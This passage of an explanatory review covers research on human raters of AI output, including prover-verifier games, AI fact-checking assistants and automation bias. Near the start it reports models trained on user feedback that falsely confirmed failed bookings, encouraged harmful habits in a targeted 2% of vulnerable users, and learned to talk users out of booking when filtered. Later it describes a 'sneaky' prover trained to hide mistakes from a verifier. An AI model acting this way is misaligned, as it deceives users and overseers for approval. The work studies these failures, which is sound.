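| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as gambling | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | Answers that led to a pleasant short-term experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
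| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The booking case is the closest example of a wrong answer being accepted as right. The user couldn't see the booking system's error message, so a false confirmation looked the same as a true one. Like the Princeton chatbot that praised unsuitable products, the model benefited from being rated before the user knew the facts.

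In the personal-problem setting, the researchers then made most users give sensible feedback and only 2% reward harmful encouragement. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, it encouraged harmful habits in these users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In another version, half the users rewarded harmful answers and only their favourite colour set them apart, and the model learned to use even this less obvious clue.

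Harm confined to one user in fifty would barely change an A/B test's average across all users. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o treated a small group of users differently in this way, though OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, chose situations in which they expected trouble, and made the booking system fail every time. They show that such behaviour can emerge, but don't claim to estimate how common it would be. It also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

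Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback, and the added safety examples improved the test scores of models that were still harmful. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

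## Two attempts to help raters: solutions trained to be checkable, and an AI fact-checking assistant

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried to make people's ratings more accurate, whereas a penalty for flattery or a filter on the training data only changes what a model learns from those ratings. OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check, so that raters need less time and effort. Google DeepMind left the answers unchanged and gave raters an assistant that searches the web, which supplies some of the facts they lack.

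### Right answers with unreadable working

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded it only when its final answer was correct. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

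In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors judged solutions from different stages of a model's training. They had 45 seconds for each one, enough to read 180 words, including the question, at 240 words a minute. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them, but they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors with the trained model's solutions. Their performance fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check matters most.

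Nobody had rewarded this model for persuading anyone. A grader that looks only at the final answer gives the model no reason to keep its working readable. (In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reading model rewarded only for right answers also wrote unconvincing arguments.)

Developers now train many reasoning models mainly on automatic checks of the final answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful the written reasoning of 12 open models is to much weaker models. They gave the weaker models part of the reasoning and recorded whether those models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, ranked first.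 All the readers were models, so the result may not apply to people.

### A game between a large model and a small one

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. The verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover, and stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

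The researchers split the problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round of training then had three steps:

1. They trained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learned to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover, telling it before each problem to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover's task is to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover's task is to write a wrong one that the verifier accepts.
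3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore stops working in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another. Training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The reward depends on both the verifier's score and the prover's role. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the researchers subtract the average score from each one's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average earns its lead if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. With invented scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 1.0 and the rewards are:

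| Solution | Verifier's score | Lead over the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover loses more for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a wrong one that is fairly convincing. The researchers chose to put convincingness first because training worked better that way. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles. The researchers suspect the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of finding mistakes, the same shortcut human raters take when they judge by surface features.

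Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

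### What people made of the checkable solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each solution. The researchers paid them for completing the work, regardless of accuracy, and didn't tell them which judgements were right. Over the rounds of training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged them as well as they had judged the starting model's solutions, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model.

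The paper shows these results in charts, without giving the percentages in its text, and doesn't report a false-acceptance rate for the helpful prover. Contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so their accuracy was

(a + 1 − f) / 2,

where a is the share of right solutions they accepted and f is the false-acceptance rate. An accuracy of 80% could mean that they accepted 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, or 70% and 10%. The rise in accuracy could therefore come from fewer wrong solutions passing, more right ones passing, or both.

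The sneaky prover's solutions give more direct evidence about false acceptance. Contractors, by contrast, judged these solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. Since the solutions were meant to be wrong, this means that contractors accepted more wrong ones. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In a later one, it worked out how much paint was needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The right figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly, and a rater in a hurry may well not check the division.

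The evidence for this decline is weak. It comes from a pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The sneaky prover is a training tool that nobody would release, but the training method does produce a model that is good at hiding mistakes alongside one that is good at explaining itself.

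In another variant, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a model for high scores from a reward model. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool over the rounds, but in the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly.

### The cost in correct answers

Solutions trained to be checkable were less often correct than solutions trained for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved only half as much improvement, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

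Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver purely for correct answers, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the original game got 22.3%.

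The translator avoids the loss of correctness, but it also has to present the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total here. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making these especially convincing. They did not test the translations on people, so it is not known whether raters would catch the errors.

The method also needs problems with known answers, because training either model requires knowing which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems. They hoped that models trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable answers in subjects without them.

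### An assistant that looks up the facts

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot's answers to real users' everyday questions in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers decided whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific. The researchers had screened them for general competence, but not for fact-checking skill or subject knowledge. The raters could do their own research online.

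The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The confidence is the share of the remaining results that agree with that verdict. If 18 of 30 remaining results are "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 60% confidence.

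On the whole set, the AI matched the gold labels 87.7% of the time. Individual raters working without help matched them 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters matched them 80.6% of the time.

The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. The researchers therefore used the raters' majority verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than people or the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

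### Which kinds of help led raters astray

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output: search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores. One group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate.

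The main risk is over-reliance, or following the assistant when it is wrong. To measure this, the researchers checked whether raters with the assistant did worse than raters without it on the sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | On all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
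| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The "about 45%" is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

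Only the combination of search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This is probably because raters still had to reach their own verdict. The quotations could also be accurate and relevant even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Raters over-relied on the assistant even though the researchers told them it made mistakes and the screen repeated that the information could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double raters' pay if they judged at least 80% of the sentences correctly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

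The debate format did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters who saw the two opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than those without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored the arguments. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Debate worked better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not improve their accuracy.

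### Practice did much of the assistant's work

In another experiment, several raters judged each low-confidence sentence with the help of its search results and quotations. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's confident verdicts gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided.

Part of that two-point difference probably came from practice. The 89.3% figure is based on ratings from the first experiment, whereas the people who rated with help in the later experiment could have taken part before. In a third wave of experiments, when raters had more experience, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI with unaided people then gave the right answer 90.3% of the time, and combining it with assisted people did so 90.5% of the time.

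The worst kind of help, showing raters everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence, also became more harmful with practice. On the 280 hard sentences, experienced raters were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with this kind. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to them a few months later.

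### Later tests of evidence and advice

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers claims to check, along with an AI's verdict and two documents it had relied on. Some conditions also included a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants mostly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, so explanations may partly replace the checking they are meant to support.

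In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases against a list of requirements. Without help, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With the AI's help, they caught most of its mistakes and matched or outperformed the AI alone on most requirements. They still accepted some of its mistakes across requirements, though only in a few cases for each.

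Jain was also the lead author of a broader follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions on general knowledge, facts, long texts and detecting deception, which more than 420 non-experts and GPT-5-mini answered. The researchers excluded one set of factual questions that were too easy for the AI. On the rest, the AI's majority verdict was right 68.9% of the time and the people's 49.9%. Letting people decide when the AI was unsure raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

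People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Participants tended to favour the AI's first suggestion, even when the second was right.

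### What each method offers a rater who doesn't know the subject

Checkable solutions mainly help someone who knows enough to follow the steps but is short of time. The contractors in Kirchner's experiment could do school arithmetic, and everything they needed was in the problem. The reasoning in an answer about a medicine may depend on a dose that the rater has no way of knowing. If the dose is wrong, a clear calculation based on it looks as sound as a correct one.

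Quotations are more useful to a non-expert rater. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the assistant checks a claim that strawberries provide much of a person's daily vitamin C. It quotes one page that lists an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. Anyone can compare those numbers. The raters in this study had no particular expertise in the topics they checked, and quotations raised their accuracy by six points while they were new to the work.

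The assistant's help still depends on which sources it finds and whether the rater can interpret them. Training it on raters' approval could also teach it to pick persuasive quotations, a risk Nakano and colleagues saw in WebGPT.

Raters may have little to contribute on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority of lay participants in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues chose the right answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, the participants scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%. The researchers think experts could do much better on both sets, but they did not recruit any.

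## How much expertise protects raters, compared across the cases

It is hard to tell from the nine cases whether experts would have done much better on those questions, because raters with more knowledge nearly always had another advantage, such as more time or better sources. The table lists each group's knowledge and other advantages, and the errors they missed. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

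| Case and raters | Subject knowledge | Time | Access to sources | Incentive | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: 13 experts | Degree and work experience in the field | 15–30 minutes a question | Own searches | $3.25 a question | Unknown; they mentioned factuality 36 times in 50 comments |
| Long answers: 56 WebGPT contractors | Mostly a degree, in any subject | About 10 minutes a pair | Quotations the model chose | Hourly pay | Unknown; they mentioned factuality 20 times in 50 comments |
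| Confident wording: crowd workers | None required | Under 3 minutes for two answers | Wikipedia and Google | £0.60 a pair | At least 91% of wrong answers in an authoritative tone |
| Imitation models: 71 crowd workers | None required | – | None supplied | About $15 an hour | Rated the copy level with ChatGPT or better on 70% of prompts, though it got half as many facts right |
| Chatbot Arena: public voters | Unknown | No limit | Anything they looked up | None | Unknown; they agreed with more careful students 73–83% of the time |
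| Cited answers: public voters | Unknown | No limit | Links in the answer | None | Irrelevant citations, which they did not penalise |
| Cited answers: 102 researchers | Graduate students with at least two publications | – | The cited sources | – | Unknown; they marked bad citations down |
| Code: 12 programmers | 3 to 8 years of programming | About 2 minutes an answer | Web search, documentation, running the code | – | 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers |
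| Code: OpenAI's contractors | Median of 5 years of Python | About 50 minutes | Manuals, running the code | Paid work | Many more planted bugs than AI critics missed |
| Training on approval: 35 readers | Experienced readers | 3 minutes | The passage | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers |
| Training on approval: 10 programmers | Python | 10 minutes | Own tests | Bonus for correct verdicts | 48% of the trained model's wrong programs |
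| GPT-4o update: ChatGPT users | Their own lives and plans | No limit | – | None | Flattery, at least at first |
| GPT-4o update: OpenAI's testers | How the model should behave | – | Many test prompts | Part of their job | Little; some felt that something was off |
| Checkable solutions: contractors | School arithmetic | 45 seconds | No calculator or paper | Pay regardless of accuracy | Nearly twice as many errors after the model trained only for right answers |
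| AI fact-checker: Prolific raters | None required | – | Own searches, plus the AI's quotations | Double pay for accuracy in one test | 36% of the hard sentences that the AI also got wrong |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the raters, because each depends on how hard the wrong answers were to spot, and researchers chose or produced those answers in different ways. For instance, the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues corrected most of the silent defects in one task and hardly any in another. A gap that wide could easily hide the difference between a beginner and an expert.

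### Conditions that researchers varied on their own

Access to sources has the best evidence of protecting raters. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, the groups of raters differed only in what the AI assistant showed them, and search results and quotations raised accuracy by six points. In the Princeton shopping experiment, customers' ratings of one chatbot fell by more than a point after they learned how their purchase had turned out, although they knew no more about televisions than before.

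Feedback on past verdicts has also been tested fairly. Across two experiments, Jones and colleagues found that their always-wrong model persuaded people less than half as often when those people learned the right answer after each conversation. A third experiment, which assigned some participants to get feedback and others not to, showed the same pattern. Raters don't need expertise to use feedback, but somebody has to know the right answer.

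Hardly any evidence isolates the effect of incentives. Participants still over-relied on the AI when Jain and colleagues offered them a bonus, but that doesn't show how much a bonus helps raters who work alone.

None of these studies gave different groups of raters different amounts of time to judge the same answers. Raters who caught an error usually took longer, but they may have slowed down because they were already suspicious. The contractors studied by McAleese and colleagues had about 50 minutes and still missed many bugs, so a long time limit doesn't guarantee that raters will catch errors.

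None of the nine cases varies expertise alone. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues also had more time and could search for themselves, and SciArena's researchers judged different answers than Search Arena's voters did. The careful raters in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji were not domain experts, so those comparisons measure care, not expertise. Wen and colleagues kept the raters the same and changed the model, so their experiment can't show the effect of expertise either.

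### Studies that come closer to a test of knowledge

The clearest comparison of experience comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

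| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. They still got more than half of those images wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored only five percentage points higher than the least experienced, so most of the protection came with the highest level of experience.

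Everyone had the same task, images and source of advice, which makes this a much better-controlled comparison than any of the nine cases. But radiologists with different amounts of experience may differ in other ways, and the experiment used images, not written answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than AI systems have in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different.

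GPQA, the graduate-level science test on which lay raters did badly, also measures how far searching can replace knowledge. When Rein and colleagues built it in 2023, they had people answer its multiple-choice questions, which have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Those who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the whole web.

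Able outsiders therefore scored only nine points above guessing after half an hour of searching. The lay participants' 44.3% on GPQA in the later study was a majority verdict, so it isn't comparable with one person's score. Models have since overtaken these experts, but the gap between the experts and the outsiders is still evidence about raters. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find online. Rating is also easier than answering in one respect, since a rater sees an explanation and may recognise a mistake in it.

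*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compares two levels of expertise in nearly the same group of people. Four computer scientists first judged AI research reports on questions they picked from a list. They and a mathematician then wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports on those. In both settings, raters took about 90 minutes to compare three reports and earned about $31 an hour.

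When an expert and an AI judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, the expert could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's after reading its reasons, or accept both as defensible. Experts kept their own verdict 15% to 17% of the time, both on their own questions and on questions they had only picked. They switched to the AI's verdict more often on the questions they had only picked, and called the difference a matter of opinion more often on their own. Deeper knowledge seems to have made them less ready to defer to the AI.

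Deeper expertise did not bring the experts closer to the AI judge overall. When they scored reports criterion by criterion, their verdicts matched the AI's 66.7% of the time on the questions they had picked and 58.7% on their own questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differed, one of the competing systems changed, and the samples had only 20 and 25 questions. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the experts or the AI were right.

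The difficulty of the question matters as well as the rater's training. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to judge models' answers to questions of varying difficulty, in areas such as addition, anagrams and geography. They found very few levels of difficulty at which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one. If raters missed errors only because they lacked knowledge, they should catch nearly every error on easy questions, so some of the errors they accept must come from not looking closely.

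### Three things expertise might do

Expertise could help a rater in three ways. The rater may already know the relevant fact, such as what blood thinners do, and need no reference. The rater may also know which claims are most likely to be wrong and focus on them. Finally, a rater who has read many fluent but mistaken accounts of their subject may stop treating fluency as evidence of accuracy.

A simple formula connects these. Let L be the share of wrong answers in which the rater examines the claim that is wrong, and R the share of those in which they then recognise the error. If raters reject wrong answers for no other reason,

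false-acceptance rate = 1 − L × R.

In an invented example, an expert and an outsider each examine the wrong claim half the time. The expert recognises 90% of the errors they examine and the outsider 20%, so they accept 55% and 90% of wrong answers. If both examine the wrong claim 80% of the time, the expert accepts 28% but the outsider still accepts 84%. Careful reading helps little without the knowledge to recognise errors, and that knowledge helps only with claims the rater examines. A confident or tidy answer can make raters less likely to examine the wrong claim.

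Dissanayake and colleagues recorded enough detail to estimate both L and R for programmers. Participants checked a relevant risk for 40 of 71 silent defects, so L was about 56%. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 40 cases, so R was 75%. The formula gives a false-acceptance rate of 58%, close to the 61% of defects that they actually handed in. The rates differ because participants corrected a couple more defects by other routes and failed to fix some that they had recognised. In 31 of the 41 cases where they didn't recognise the defect through such a check, they had never checked a relevant risk, so the main problem for these participants, who could all program, was knowing where to look.

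The cases most clearly support the first role of expertise, supplying the fact. Raters caught or missed some of the errors depending on whether they knew what blood thinners do, if REINFORCE has a critic, or how a particular Python library works. This knowledge was narrow, which may be why a degree in the general field often helped so little.

There is also good evidence that expertise directs attention, although the comparisons are less tidy. Of the two people who judged the microphone answer in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only the scientist noticed that its tests were in the wrong order. The researchers also watched ten scientists at work and saw them deliberately test the system, for instance by checking whether it had used a paper's figures as well as its text.

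*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a task that depends more on reading than on facts. Experts and crowd workers rated how well replies in the same conversations responded to a person's feelings. In the conversations the researchers examined closely, crowd workers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was dismissive or validating, but experts never did. One crowd worker cited "I reconnected with an old friend" as evidence of communication about feelings, though the words don't mention any. Raters had all the information they needed in the text, so the experts' advantage probably came from knowing what to look for, though they may also have taken more care.

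Experts can also miss errors they know enough to catch because they aren't paying close attention. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists, and only one set out to check the citations without being prompted. Others found wrong ones by accident. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They could find many of these cancers on their own, but the missing prompts seem to have made them look less closely. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

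The evidence is weakest for the claim that expertise makes raters trust style less. Most of the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study preferred an honest admission that the system lacked information to a doubtful attempt at an answer, whereas Hosking's crowd workers gave cautious answers the lowest scores. But the two groups did different tasks, and nobody has tested the idea directly by showing domain experts and lay raters the same answers in confident and cautious versions.

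Training in how AI fails doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received language model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

Experts may also trust wrong advice for reasons other than its style. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, without persuasive prose, and many followed it. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians' accuracy suffered about as much when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were best at resisting a model's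 arguments. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. These results concern undergraduates answering general reasoning questions, but they raise the possibility that a habit of thinking things through protects people in a way that subject knowledge doesn't.

### Where expertise stops helping

Experts disagree with each other, so hiring one does not produce a gold label. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55.0% of the time. Much of the disagreement involved ties, since the figure rises to 82.9% if cases where one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner count as half an agreement. The experts also disagreed more when the systems were of similar quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging work at different quality levels, an annotator's choice between two levels matched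 the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. The annotators usually saw different versions of the work, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Some experts also miss errors when an AI evaluates work in their own field. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the planted false positives (reporting something that wasn't there) and 40% of the false negatives (overlooking something that was). The false negatives may have been harder to catch because the experts had to notice something the AI hadn't mentioned.

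A model that outperforms specialists creates a harder problem, because when the two disagree, the specialist may be wrong. In a randomised trial reported by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with conventional references and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from using it, but they may have prompted it poorly, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions.

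Specialists may do better with AI when they can easily check its output. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that experts do well on such tasks because the system points to a place in the image that the radiologist can inspect. He thinks a diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis independently. The trials did not test this hypothesis.

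Judging a long answer to an open question is more like judging the written diagnosis. Google DeepMind's assistant made part of that task more like judging the mammogram, because its quotations direct raters to a few lines they can read.

Expertise may also weaken with use of AI. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI detection and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the effect is real, it would matter for companies that use the same specialists to work with a model and to judge it.

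### Why the same feature can help one answer and hurt another

Raters without expertise don't all favor long answers. The WebGPT contractors praised short answers in their comments, while voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose long ones. A developer therefore couldn't correct both groups' ratings by subtracting a penalty for length.

Part of the difference arises because OpenAI told the contractors to count irrelevant material against an answer, and because every extra sentence gave them more to check. Arena voters ask their own questions and may take a longer answer as a sign of effort. The contractors' choices did not favour short answers overall, so they may also have named conciseness as a reason because it is easy to put into words.

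The kind of question also matters. Search Arena's voters gave length less weight when they wanted a single fact. Extra words help a reader compare holiday destinations but are mostly a nuisance to someone who only wants the date of a battle. The same person could therefore look biased towards length on one question and against it on another, with no change in knowledge.

Experts vary just as much in their preference for longer answers. Hou and colleagues found that one group of researchers strongly preferred longer answers and another had no reliable preference, although both groups could consult the cited sources. A preference for length is therefore a poor indicator of whether a rater knows the subject.

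It is also hard to tell when a preference for longer answers is a mistake. In *JudgmentBench*, the better work tended to be longer because the researchers had designed the quality levels that way. They estimated that about two-thirds of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. The annotators might have favoured length itself, or they might have correctly recognised the better work, in which case a penalty for length would discount good judgement. To tell these apart, researchers need pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, as in Wu and Aji's experiment, where even the careful raters ranked a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one.
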